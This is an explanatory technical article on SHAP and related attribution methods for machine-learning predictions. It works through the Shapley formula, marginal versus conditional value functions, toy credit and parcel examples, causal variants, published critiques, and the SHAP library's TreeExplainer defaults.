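# When SHAP and similar explanations mislead, and how to check them by changing the inputs

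## What SHAP and similar methods calculate

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods that explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input a score for its contribution to that prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, basing it on a game theory rule for dividing a payoff among players that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. SHAP is now among the most widely used explanation tools in lending, hiring and medicine.

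A trained model can be treated here as a function that takes a row of values, called features, and returns a number, such as the probability that a borrower will default. A feature might be an income, a word or a pixel. Training adjusts the function until its outputs fit past cases, and in a large model the resulting formula is too complicated for anyone to see from it why the model gave a particular output. A post-hoc explanation is an attempt to find those reasons afterwards with a separate method. SHAP uses attributions, which are scores that each assign part of the prediction to one feature.

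*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical situation. A credit model classes an applicant, Alice, as high risk, and the lender refuses her loan. When she asks why, she gets an explanation that lists her savings status, employment history and credit duration as the top three features.

The law in several places gives Alice a right to such an answer. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the official interpretation of the rule on credit refusals. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, and these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The agency adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. In Europe, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) on a case in which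 an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer is entitled to learn which personal data went into the decision and how the procedure used them. It suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far changes in their data would have changed the result.

### Plausible and faithful

Alice's list is plausible, meaning that a person would find it convincing. A loan officer asked to guess would probably have named the same things. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model does. Alice's list could be plausible but unfaithful if the model relied on something else.

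Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse plausibility with faithfulness, and that this is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge trusts reasoning the model never followed, which may be worse than having no explanation. People can't check faithfulness by inspecting the explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge it wouldn't need it. Improvements in users' decisions are also weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions that come with highlighted words and would make better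 decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works.

Attributions can become much more plausible while the model's behaviour hardly changes. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained image classifiers to recognise items of clothing pasted onto photographic backgrounds. They also planted a shortcut, such as a coloured square in the corner, that predicted the answer in the training images but not in the test images. Some of the models received an extra training goal, which was that their attributions should fall on the clothing. On average, this raised the agreement between attributions and the outline of the item by up to 14 percentage points, but accuracy without the shortcut rose by at most 1.6 points. Showing the model the clothing with everything else masked out during training raised accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points. The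 images were artificial and the training signal was a gradient map, so the figures do not carry over to SHAP on loan data, but they do give a reason not to judge an explanation by how sensible it looks.

An explanation can look implausible and still describe the model correctly. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) explained a text classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. The explanation of one post gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no bearing on either subject. The model really was relying on these words. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those texts belonged to the atheism class.

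Faithfulness is a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg stress. A few scores cannot fully describe what a complicated function does. To judge how much they describe, a reader has to know what they measure.

### The Shapley formula

Shapley's rule divides a group's earnings among its members. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains it with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees turn up. An employee's share is the difference in profit between a group of colleagues with that employee and the same group without them, averaged over all possible groups.

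SHAP treats features as the employees and the model's output as the profit. Write $N$ for the set of all $d$ features and $S$ for a coalition, a set of features whose values count as known. Write $v(S)$ for the output that the model is taken to give when only the features in $S$ are known. The score of feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

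The term in brackets is the marginal contribution of $i$, which is how much the output changes when $i$ is added to the features already known. The sum runs over every coalition of features that excludes $i$.

The fraction in front is a weight. If the features become known one at a time in random order, the weight of $S$ is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With three features, $i$ comes first in a third of all orders, so the empty coalition has weight 1/3. It comes last in another third, so the coalition of both other features also has weight 1/3. In the remaining third, $i$ comes second, so the two coalitions with a single member have weight 1/6 each. A Shapley value is therefore the average change in output when the feature becomes known, taken over all orders.

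### What it means for a feature to be missing

Most models cannot make a prediction when some of their input features are missing. Take a model with three features and an applicant with a good payment history, low savings and a large loan. To calculate $v$ for the coalition that contains only the payment history, we have to substitute something for the savings and the loan size. The value function specifies how to do this. Chen and colleagues point out that machine-learning models are not coalitional games by default, so somebody has to turn them into one.

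Two value functions dominate in practice. In both, $x$ is the case to explain, $x_S$ its known values, and $\bar{S}$ the set of missing features. Marginal SHAP fills in the missing features from other rows, whatever the known values are:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\bigl[f(x_S, z_{\bar{S}})\bigr] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} f\bigl(x_S, z^{(k)}_{\bar{S}}\bigr).$$

The rows $z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(m)}$ are the background data, usually a sample from the training set. For the applicant above, the method keeps the good payment history, takes the savings and loan size from the first background row, runs the model on the result, and repeats this for every other background row. The average of the outputs is $v$. Many papers call this variant interventional SHAP. The SHAP library's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 randomly chosen background rows for tree models.

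Conditional SHAP fills in the missing features with values that are likely given the known ones:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

Here the savings and the loan size must come from people with good payment histories. This is harder to calculate, because the data seldom contain enough matching rows. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person who is 5.879 feet tall. Hardly anyone else in a dataset will have exactly that height, so the average may be based on a few people or only that person. Practical versions either accept near matches or fit a second model to predict the missing values, and that model's errors affect the scores.

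*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the two definitions give the same scores if the features are statistically independent. In most real data the features are correlated, so the scores differ. The definitions are easy to confuse because Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional expectation and introduced the marginal one as an approximation for independent features, yet the popular algorithms Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP typically calculate marginal values. Researchers still disagree about which definition is better.

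### A case worked by hand

Let a small model return a risk score from two yes-or-no features: $a = 1$ if the applicant has missed a payment, and $b = 1$ if the applicant has changed jobs in the past year. The model is

$$f = 4a + 2b + 2ab.$$

The last term adds 2 points when $a$ and $b$ are both 1. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are independent, so the marginal and conditional value functions agree, and each is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The case to explain has $a = b = 1$ and a score of 8.

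| Known features | Possible outputs | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 2, 4, 8 | 3.5 |
| $a$ only | 4, 8 | 6 |
| $b$ only | 2, 8 | 5 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 8 | 8 |

With two features there are two orders. If $a$ becomes known first, it moves the average from 3.5 to 6, a gain of 2.5, and $b$ then adds 2. If $b$ comes first, it adds 1.5 and $a$ then adds 3. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_a = \tfrac{1}{2}(2.5 + 3) = 2.75, \qquad \phi_b = \tfrac{1}{2}(1.5 + 2) = 1.75.$$

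The SHAP scores sum to 4.5, the difference between this applicant's score of 8 and the average score of 3.5. SHAP has split up that difference rather than the full 8.

The term $4a$ contributes 4 for this applicant and 2 on average, so $a$ gets the difference of 2. Likewise, $b$ gets 1 from $2b$. The joint term $2ab$ is worth 2 here and 0.5 on average, and the two features split the difference of 1.5 equally, getting 0.75 each. This equal split is a convention of Shapley's rule and is not part of the model.

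If the applicant had never missed a payment, the score would have been lower by 6, not 2.75, because setting $a$ to 0 while $b$ stays at 1 takes the output from 8 to 2.

The scores also depend on the comparison group. Suppose that every applicant in the background data had missed a payment and kept their job ($a = 1$, $b = 0$). The starting average is now 4. Learning $a$ changes nothing, since everyone in the group shares that value, and learning $b$ raises the output to 8. The missed payment now gets 0 and the job change gets 4, for the same model and the same applicant. Neither this result nor the earlier one is wrong, because they compare the applicant with different groups. Credit regulation also allows different comparison groups. The CFPB accepts reasons that a lender picks by comparing the refused applicant with either the average of all applicants or those who only just passed.

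### What the axioms guarantee

Much of SHAP's standing rests on a uniqueness theorem. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out the four conditions, or axioms, behind it:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the difference between $v$ with all features known and $v$ with none known.
- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
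- **Dummy:** a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Only the Shapley formula meets all four. In the piecemeal calculation above, linearity justified treating each term of the model separately, and symmetry required splitting the joint term equally. Lundberg and Lee derived the same formula from slightly different conditions. These include consistency, which requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition.

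All of these conditions concern $v$. They determine the answer once someone has chosen a value function, but not whether that function suits the user's question. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing axioms about the game with axioms about the model. The dummy condition is the most likely to mislead, since readers can take it to mean that a feature the model never uses will get zero. This is true of marginal SHAP, but conditional SHAP may give an unused feature a nonzero value because the feature can carry information about those the model does use.

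*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example showing that the axioms guarantee little even when the features are uncorrelated. The model has two yes-or-no features, $p$ and $q$, and all four combinations are equally likely. When $p = 1$, the output is 1 whatever $q$ is. When $p = 0$, the output is 1.5 if $q = 1$ and −0.5 if $q = 0$. For the case $p = q = 1$, the coalition values are 0.75 with nothing known, 1 with $p$ known, 1.25 with $q$ known and 1 with both known. Learning $p$ first raises the value by 0.25 and learning it second lowers the value by 0.25, so $p$ gets a score of exactly 0 even though $p = 1$ alone fixes the output. Feature $q$ gets 0.25.

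For this applicant, though, $p$ alone determines the output. As long as $p$ stays at 1, changing $q$ cannot change the prediction. Létoffé and colleagues conclude that SHAP's usual value function is flawed, and they propose another, based on which sets of features suffice to guarantee the prediction. The 0 is the correct average of +0.25 and −0.25, and a defender of SHAP could answer that nobody promised anything else. But a user who takes the 0 to mean that the model ignores this feature is wrong, even though the calculation satisfies all four axioms.

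### Why the tools sample

The formula uses $v$ for every coalition, and $d$ features form $2^d$ coalitions. The toy model has 4, a model with ten features has 1,024, and one with twenty has 1,048,576. Marginal SHAP also runs the model once per background row for each coalition, so explaining one prediction with twenty features and 100 rows takes about 105 million runs. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at around twenty features.

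The structure of some models allows a faster calculation. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. For decision trees, which predict by a sequence of yes-or-no splits, TreeSHAP works through the branches without listing the coalitions. Its running time grows with the number of trees and leaves and with the square of the depth.

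Marzouk and colleagues studied where such shortcuts work. For single trees, and for ensembles of trees that predict a number, marginal SHAP can be computed in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows manageably with the size of the problem. Conditional SHAP on the same models is NP-hard when the distribution comes from a finite dataset, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. For the neural networks they studied, even the simplest variant, which uses a single reference row in place of background data, is intractable.

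So for most large models, the software estimates the Shapley values. One approach draws random orders of the features and averages each feature's marginal contributions. The variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so halving the typical error takes four times as many. Kernel SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's original paper, instead draws coalitions and fits a linear regression to the model's outputs on them. It weights the coalitions so that, if all of them are included, the regression coefficients equal the Shapley values. Very small and very large coalitions get the most weight. With ten features, a coalition of one has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five.

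Researchers keep developing better estimators. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) presents one that fits only the part of the value function that changes sign when known and missing features are swapped, because the other part cancels out of the Shapley formula. Any sampling method still leaves some randomness in the result, and Hwang and colleagues found that a repeat run for Alice put three different features at the top.

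Kernel SHAP adapted its regression from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced a year earlier. LIME makes perturbed copies of the case, for instance by deleting random words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original and keeping only a few features, and presents the coefficients as the explanation. If the model diagnoses a patient with flu, LIME might show sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The linear model is meant to match the original model only near this case, and it can fail even there if the original model's output curves sharply nearby. LIME's weights are a matter of judgement, and its coefficients are generally not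 Shapley values. On the toy risk model, if removing a feature means setting it to 0, a plain weighted fit gives a coefficient between 5 and 6 for $a$ and between 3 and 4 for $b$, depending on how quickly the weights fall off with distance from the case. SHAP gave 2.75 and 1.75.

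## Decide what the explanation is meant to show

The small risk model has now produced four numbers for the same missed payment, ranging from 0 to 6. All four are calculated correctly, but they are answers to different questions. Before reading a SHAP chart, it helps to write the question as a full sentence and check whether this kind of score can answer it.

### Four questions behind one chart

Suppose a SHAP chart puts savings at the top of the reasons for Alice's refusal. A reader could take that in at least four ways:

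- The model relies on savings. If the savings field held another value and every other field stayed the same, the output would change.
- Savings carry information about the outcome. Knowing them helps to predict who will default.
- Savings affect the outcome. If people had more money in the bank, fewer of them would default.
- Alice should save more. With a larger balance she would get the loan.

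Some of these claims can be true while others are false. If people with steady jobs both save more and repay more, savings may predict repayment without causing it. A model trained on such data could rely on the savings field, so a larger balance might get Alice her loan without making her more likely to repay it. If the lender deletes the field, the model can no longer rely on it, but savings still predict repayment as well as before. Advising Alice is even harder, because real-life changes rarely affect only one field. If she takes a better-paid job to save more, her employment history starts again from zero.

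Researchers mix these questions up too. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and found 150 that had used one of them to explain a model. In 42% of the 150, the researchers drew conclusions about the data rather than the model, such as which smartphone features customers prefer. Ragodos and colleagues then tested such readings on simulated data with linear effects they had set. Even when the features were independent and the model predicted well, the scores typically failed to match the true effects, and their signs were often wrong. The match got worse as the number of features grew.

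One reason is visible in the rule for linear models given earlier. With $\beta_i$ for the coefficient and $\mu_i$ for the feature's average, it is

$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i).$$

Suppose each extra €1,000 of income lowers a risk score by 2 points and the average income is €40,000. An applicant who earns €30,000 gets a SHAP score of +20 for income, one who earns €50,000 gets −20, and one who earns the average gets 0, even though an extra €1,000 has the same effect for all three. Ragodos and colleagues recommend a partial remedy, which is to divide each score by the applicant's income minus the average. In this example, that gives −2 per €1,000 for everyone except the average earner, whose difference is zero. Their main advice is to use SHAP to generate hypotheses about the data and to test them by other means.

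### The dispute over missing features

The dispute between marginal and conditional SHAP is easiest to follow with a model that receives two features and ignores the second, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. Let both features be standard normal (a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1), with a correlation of 0.9. The case to explain has $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, so the output is 1.

| Known features | $v$, marginal | $v$, conditional |
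|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 0.9 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only where $x_2$ is known and $x_1$ is missing. Marginal SHAP then draws $x_1$ from the whole population, where it averages 0. Conditional SHAP draws it from cases with $x_2 = 1$, where it averages 0.9. Marginal SHAP therefore gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0, while conditional SHAP gives

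$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.9) = 0.55, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.45.$$

So nearly half the credit goes to $x_2$, a feature the model never uses. Changing $x_2$ to any other number leaves the output at 1.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used a similar example to defend marginal SHAP. They separate a property of a person from the number that someone enters into the model. In the world, income and savings may share causes. Inside the computer, the inputs are the causes of the output, and a user can overwrite one input without disturbing the rest. The notation $do(X_S = x_S)$, which comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, stands for setting features to certain values by hand, as opposed to observing that they have those values. For the inputs of a model,

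$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

and the right-hand side is the marginal value function. Hence the name interventional SHAP. Janzing and colleagues argue that what Lundberg and Lee introduced as an approximation was the right definition all along, and that people who "improve" SHAP by estimating conditional values more accurately are making it worse.

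One paper they criticized was *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019). Aas and colleagues object that Kernel SHAP fills in missing features as if all features were independent, which they rarely are, and that the resulting scores may be very wrong. They tried several ways of estimating the missing values from the known ones. One fits a multivariate normal distribution to the data. Another, a Gaussian copula, keeps each feature's own distribution and uses the normal distribution only to model how the features depend on each other. A third weights real rows by how closely they match the case on the known features. This third method worked very well with up to about three known features, but the methods based on the normal distribution did better with more. In a simulation with three normally distributed features and a linear model, all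 the new methods beat Kernel SHAP once the correlation exceeded 0.05.

However, Aas and colleagues measured success by closeness to the conditional Shapley values. Their experiments therefore show that conditional SHAP can be estimated well, at least in small problems, but not that it is the right thing to estimate. By their measure, the scores of 1 and 0 for $f = x_1$ would each count as wrong by 0.45.

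Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2021) make better arguments against marginal SHAP in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*. Marginal SHAP runs the model on hybrid rows, which combine some of the explained case's values with values from another row, and the model may behave erratically on combinations that were not in its training data. The paper also shows that marginal SHAP can miss discrimination. If a sensitive feature can be worked out from the others, a developer can rewrite the model to calculate it from them instead of using it directly. The feature's marginal score then drops to 0, although the decisions stay the same.

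Frye and colleagues did something close to this with census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The second version made the same predictions as the first on 98.5% of the data. Its overall marginal score for sex was zero, but the two versions had similar conditional scores.

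Whether that zero is an error depends on the question. It correctly shows that the second network no longer relies on the field for sex. But someone checking for discrimination needs to know whether the predictions still follow sex through other fields, and for them the zero is dangerous. Frye and colleagues describe conditional scores as measuring dependence on the information in a feature. They support this with a model that predicts LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible sets of those ten features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. These gains agreed with the original model's conditional SHAP scores. Conditional SHAP can therefore show how useful a feature is for predicting the outcome, if the model fits the data well.

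In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, concluded that neither marginal nor conditional SHAP is right in general. They recommended marginal SHAP for scores that are "true to the model" and conditional SHAP for scores that are "true to the data", and they tested each recommendation once.

The test for the model used a logistic regression trained to predict default on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. Each applicant's features were ranked by SHAP score, and up to ten were set to their averages, one at a time in order of rank. The predicted log odds of default fell much further when the ranking came from marginal SHAP. That result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal score $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ is exactly the amount by which the output falls when the feature moves to its average. The test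 also doesn't show what applicants should do, since the features included age, which they can't change.

In an example where the aim was to learn about the data, Chen, Janizek and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, chosen at random, plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal SHAP, perhaps because the lasso had dropped some of those genes and kept their correlated neighbours. But marginal SHAP gave similar results when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. This was also much faster, since fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating conditional SHAP took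 six hours.

In another example, Chen, Janizek and colleagues used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI), to predict five-year mortality in a US health survey of 25,535 people. Marginal SHAP gave BMI no credit. When they included BMI in the list of features to explain, conditional SHAP gave it some of the credit and gave the other four features less. They say this can help find models that rely on proxies for an excluded sensitive feature, though a simple correlation analysis can find these too.

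In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) rejects the compromise and argues that nobody should use conditional SHAP on correlated features. With two features, conditional SHAP averages the scores from two opposite causal assumptions. For $f = x_1$, if $x_1$ drives $x_2$, then $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. If $x_2$ drives $x_1$, then $x_1$ gets 0.1 and $x_2$ gets 0.9. The averages are 0.55 for $x_1$ and 0.45 for $x_2$. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional SHAP treats correlation as causation in both directions at once. This is a good argument against reading conditional scores as causes, but it doesn't apply to someone who only wants to know what a feature reveals. Rozenfeld also regards the unrealistic rows of marginal SHAP as a practical problem that better data or models can at least partly fix.

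Much of this dispute goes away once each side states its question. A loan applicant or an auditor who asks what the model relies on should want marginal scores and then worry about hybrid rows. Conditional scores suit a question about how much information a feature carries about the model's output. Whoever presents them should say that this is what they show, because most readers will assume that the model uses a feature with a score of 0.45.

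### Diluted credit and reversed signs

In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (September 2026), Mohseni, Raff and Gaur work out how badly conditional scores can mislead such a reader. They study detectors that classify Windows program files from measurements such as byte frequencies, text strings and file headers. Many of these measurements overlap, and packing a program (compressing or encrypting its contents) changes several of them together. Mohseni and colleagues prove three results about conditional SHAP.

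Redundancy dilutes credit. Suppose $m$ features each reveal the same hidden fact and the model reads only one of them. Whichever feature becomes known first reveals the fact, and the others then add nothing. Each feature comes first in $1/m$ of the orders in which they can become known, so each gets $1/m$ of the credit. For $f = x_1$ with $x_1 = 1$, adding one exact copy of $x_1$ cuts its score from 1 to 0.5, and adding nine copies cuts it to 0.1, even though the model stays the same.

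A feature need not be an exact copy to take credit. If the model's output is $g(B)$ and a second feature $R$ plays no part in it, then

$$\phi_R = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[g(B) \mid R = r] - \mathbb{E}[g(B)]\bigr).$$

The unused feature gets half of the amount by which knowing it shifts the expected output. The 0.45 above is half of 0.9.

The sign of $x_2$'s score therefore depends on the dataset. If the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ were −0.9 in another dataset, the same model and case would give scores of −0.45 for $x_2$ and 1.45 for $x_1$. An analyst who explained one malware detector using two collections of files could find that a feature counts as evidence of malware in the first collection and against it in the second, even though the detector never uses that feature.

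The proofs are sound, but the accompanying experiment is harder to interpret. Mohseni and colleagues trained two tree-based detectors, LightGBM and XGBoost, on EMBER-2018, a public collection of files. Both had an AUC of 0.99, meaning they ranked a random malicious file above a random harmless one 99% of the time. Mohseni and colleagues then added exact copies of features. According to the theory, originals with one copy each should lose 50% of their credit. For 20 such pairs in LightGBM, the originals' total credit fell from 4.08 to 2.06, a loss of 49.5%, and the copies received 2.26.

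The results for XGBoost were far less regular. As the number of copies rose to 100, the original features lost an average of 37.9% of their credit, with a median loss of 28.9%. Some groups of features lost more than 80%, and the originals gained credit at some settings.

Mohseni and colleagues say that they held the detectors fixed, and they blame the shift in credit on the explanation alone. But their account of the results suggests that they retrained the detectors. They attribute XGBoost's irregular results to the way it picks splits among exact duplicates, and LightGBM's levelling-off to further copies entering few or no splits. A tree model picks its splits during training and cannot split on a column that was missing then, so they must have retrained the detectors with the copies in the data, although they never state this outright. A retrained detector may really use the copies, in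 which case they deserve their credit. Unchanged accuracy doesn't rule this out, because a copy predicts exactly as well as the original.

The results also match the theory closely only when there is one copy. As more copies are added, the theory predicts that the original feature's loss approaches 100%, but the LightGBM losses settled between 40% and 50%. Mohseni and colleagues do not name the SHAP variant they used in this test either. A cleaner test would train the model once, then add the copies only to the list of features being explained. Marginal SHAP would then give each copy a score of 0, and exact conditional SHAP would give it the same score as the original.

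### Features that matter only in combination

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a useful feature. A suppressor is a feature that does not help predict the outcome by itself but improves predictions by removing noise from another feature. Suppose the outcome is $y = z$ and the model receives $x_1 = z + n$ and $x_2 = n$, where $z$ and $n$ are independent. For example, $y$ could be the weight of the goods in a parcel, $x_1$ the weight of the whole parcel and $x_2$ the weight of the packaging, each measured as a deviation from its average.

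The best model is $f = x_1 - x_2$, which recovers $y$ exactly. It relies equally on the total weight and the packaging weight, although the packaging weight alone doesn't help predict the weight of the goods. If $z$ and $n$ have equal variance, the total weight alone accounts for half of the variance in $y$, and adding the packaging weight accounts for the rest.

Take a parcel with $z = 1$ and $n = 2$, so that $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 2$ and the prediction is 1. By the linear formula, marginal SHAP gives the total weight +3 and the packaging −2. For conditional SHAP, let $z$ and $n$ be standard normal. Knowing only that $x_1 = 3$, the best guess for $z$ is 1.5. Knowing only $x_2$, the best guess stays at 0. The scores are

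$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1.5 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = 1.25, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1.5) = -0.25.$$

The −2 fairly describes how the model relies on the packaging weight. If someone enters a packaging weight one unit higher and leaves the total alone, the prediction falls by 1. The −2 does not mean that heavily packed parcels tend to contain lighter goods, because packaging weight and goods weight are unrelated. It also does not mean that changing the real packaging would change the prediction, since adding a unit of padding raises both $x_1$ and $x_2$ by one and leaves the prediction the same. Conditional SHAP shrinks the packaging's score but does not make it zero, because the packaging weight is still informative once the total is known.

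An expert who looks at such a chart may reject it because the feature "has nothing to do with" the outcome. An analyst can check this by comparing each large score with the feature's own correlation with the outcome. If the correlation is close to zero, the feature may be a suppressor, it may matter only jointly with another feature, or the model may have picked up noise. Retraining without the feature and measuring accuracy on new data helps to distinguish these cases. In the parcel example, accuracy would drop sharply.

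### Variants that bring in causes

Neither marginal nor conditional SHAP uses any knowledge of which feature influences which. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, propose a value function that does. It computes the model's average output if someone changed the known features in the world and the change then spread to the features they influence. For $f = x_1$ at the case $(1, 1)$, the scores depend on why the features are correlated. Each cell below gives the score of $x_1$, then the score of $x_2$.

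| Source of the correlation | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ influences $x_1$ | 1, 0 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| $x_1$ influences $x_2$ | 1, 0 | 0.55, 0.45 | 1, 0 |
| a hidden common cause | 1, 0 | 0.55, 0.45 | 1, 0 |
| each influences the other | 1, 0 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.55, 0.45 |

If $x_2$ influences $x_1$, changing $x_2$ would change the output, so it is reasonable to give $x_2$ some credit even though the model never reads it. Heskes and colleagues illustrate this with bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They compare a day in October 2012 with one in December 2012. The temperature was about 13°C on both days, and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals for each. Marginal SHAP gives nearly the same explanation for both predictions, crediting mostly temperature. The causal scores also credit the season, which affects the temperature, so they differ between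 a cool October day and a mild December one.

Someone has to supply the causal knowledge this method uses. They have to specify at least a partial order of which features come before which. For features that share a place in the order, they also have to decide whether a hidden common cause or mutual influence explains the correlation. They can't determine this from the data, because all four rows of the table fit exactly the same data. The software of Heskes and colleagues also assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution.

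Even with the right causal order, these scores measure what causes the prediction, not what causes default. If the model omits something that makes people default, the scores will not show its effect. Causal scores come closer to showing what Alice should change, because they account for how changing one input can change others. But they are still averages over many orders, and they do not show whether a particular change would get her the loan.

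In *Causal SHAP*, Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to learn the causal order from the data. Their method starts by linking every pair of variables, then deletes a link if the two are independent once certain others are known. It gives the remaining links a direction where the pattern of dependence allows, and estimates how strong each effect is. To fill in missing features, it uses linear regressions on their causes, with normally distributed noise. Finally, it multiplies each feature's score by the feature's share of the estimated causal effects on the real outcome and rescales the results so that they add up correctly. The method assumes that no hidden variable influences the data, which is a strong assumption in medicine or lending.

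That last step makes the scores unreliable as an account of the model. Ng and colleagues simulated data in which smoking and stress raise the risk of lung cancer and also make people drink more coffee, while coffee has no effect on the risk. Kernel SHAP gave coffee a score of 1.95. Causal SHAP gave it 0, which Ng and colleagues count as correct. The 0 correctly describes coffee's effect on lung cancer, but Kernel SHAP normally gives 0 to a feature that the model ignores, so the 1.95 suggests that this model did use coffee. Someone checking whether the model had picked up a misleading correlation would conclude from the 0 that it had not.

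Causal SHAP did only slightly better than Kernel SHAP on real data. Ng and colleagues gave a model features in order from most to least important and measured its AUC as they added them. Causal SHAP scored 0.859 and Kernel SHAP 0.855 on data about irritable bowel syndrome, and 0.627 and 0.626 on data about colorectal cancer. Both differences were smaller than the standard deviation across runs, which ranged from 0.015 to 0.03.

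*Corr-SHAP* (El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues, 2026) also aims to handle correlated features, but uses no causal knowledge. It is a form of conditional SHAP that assumes normally distributed features and estimates their correlations from the data. By default, it replaces each missing feature with its expected value given the known ones. This saves time, but when the model is not linear, the output for an average input generally differs from the average output. For example, if $f = x^2$ and $x$ is standard normal, the output at the average input is 0 and the average output is 1.

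In one test, El Hamdi and colleagues generated four features with correlations of about 0.99 and made the outcome depend only on the sign of $x_1$. Corr-SHAP spread the credit evenly over all four. Other methods put most of it on $x_1$ or $x_2$, which they describe as a failure. Concentrating the credit this way is a failure if the aim is to find every feature that carries the information. But if the model mostly uses $x_1$, spreading the credit evenly is the dilution that Mohseni and colleagues warn about.

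### What the SHAP library calculates for tree models

Charts rarely show which value function produced them. For tree models, the value function depends on how the user called the software. In the current SHAP documentation, `TreeExplainer` has a `feature_perturbation` option that defaults to "auto". If the user supplies background data, "auto" selects "interventional", which is marginal SHAP. Otherwise, it selects "tree_path_dependent". The default's label has changed, but its behaviour has been similar for years. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) notes that the library used the marginal version whenever the user supplied a reference dataset.

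The short call `shap.TreeExplainer(model)` therefore does not calculate marginal SHAP. To get it, the user has to pass the data and can state the setting explicitly:

```python
shap.TreeExplainer(
    model,
    data=background,
    feature_perturbation="interventional",
)
```

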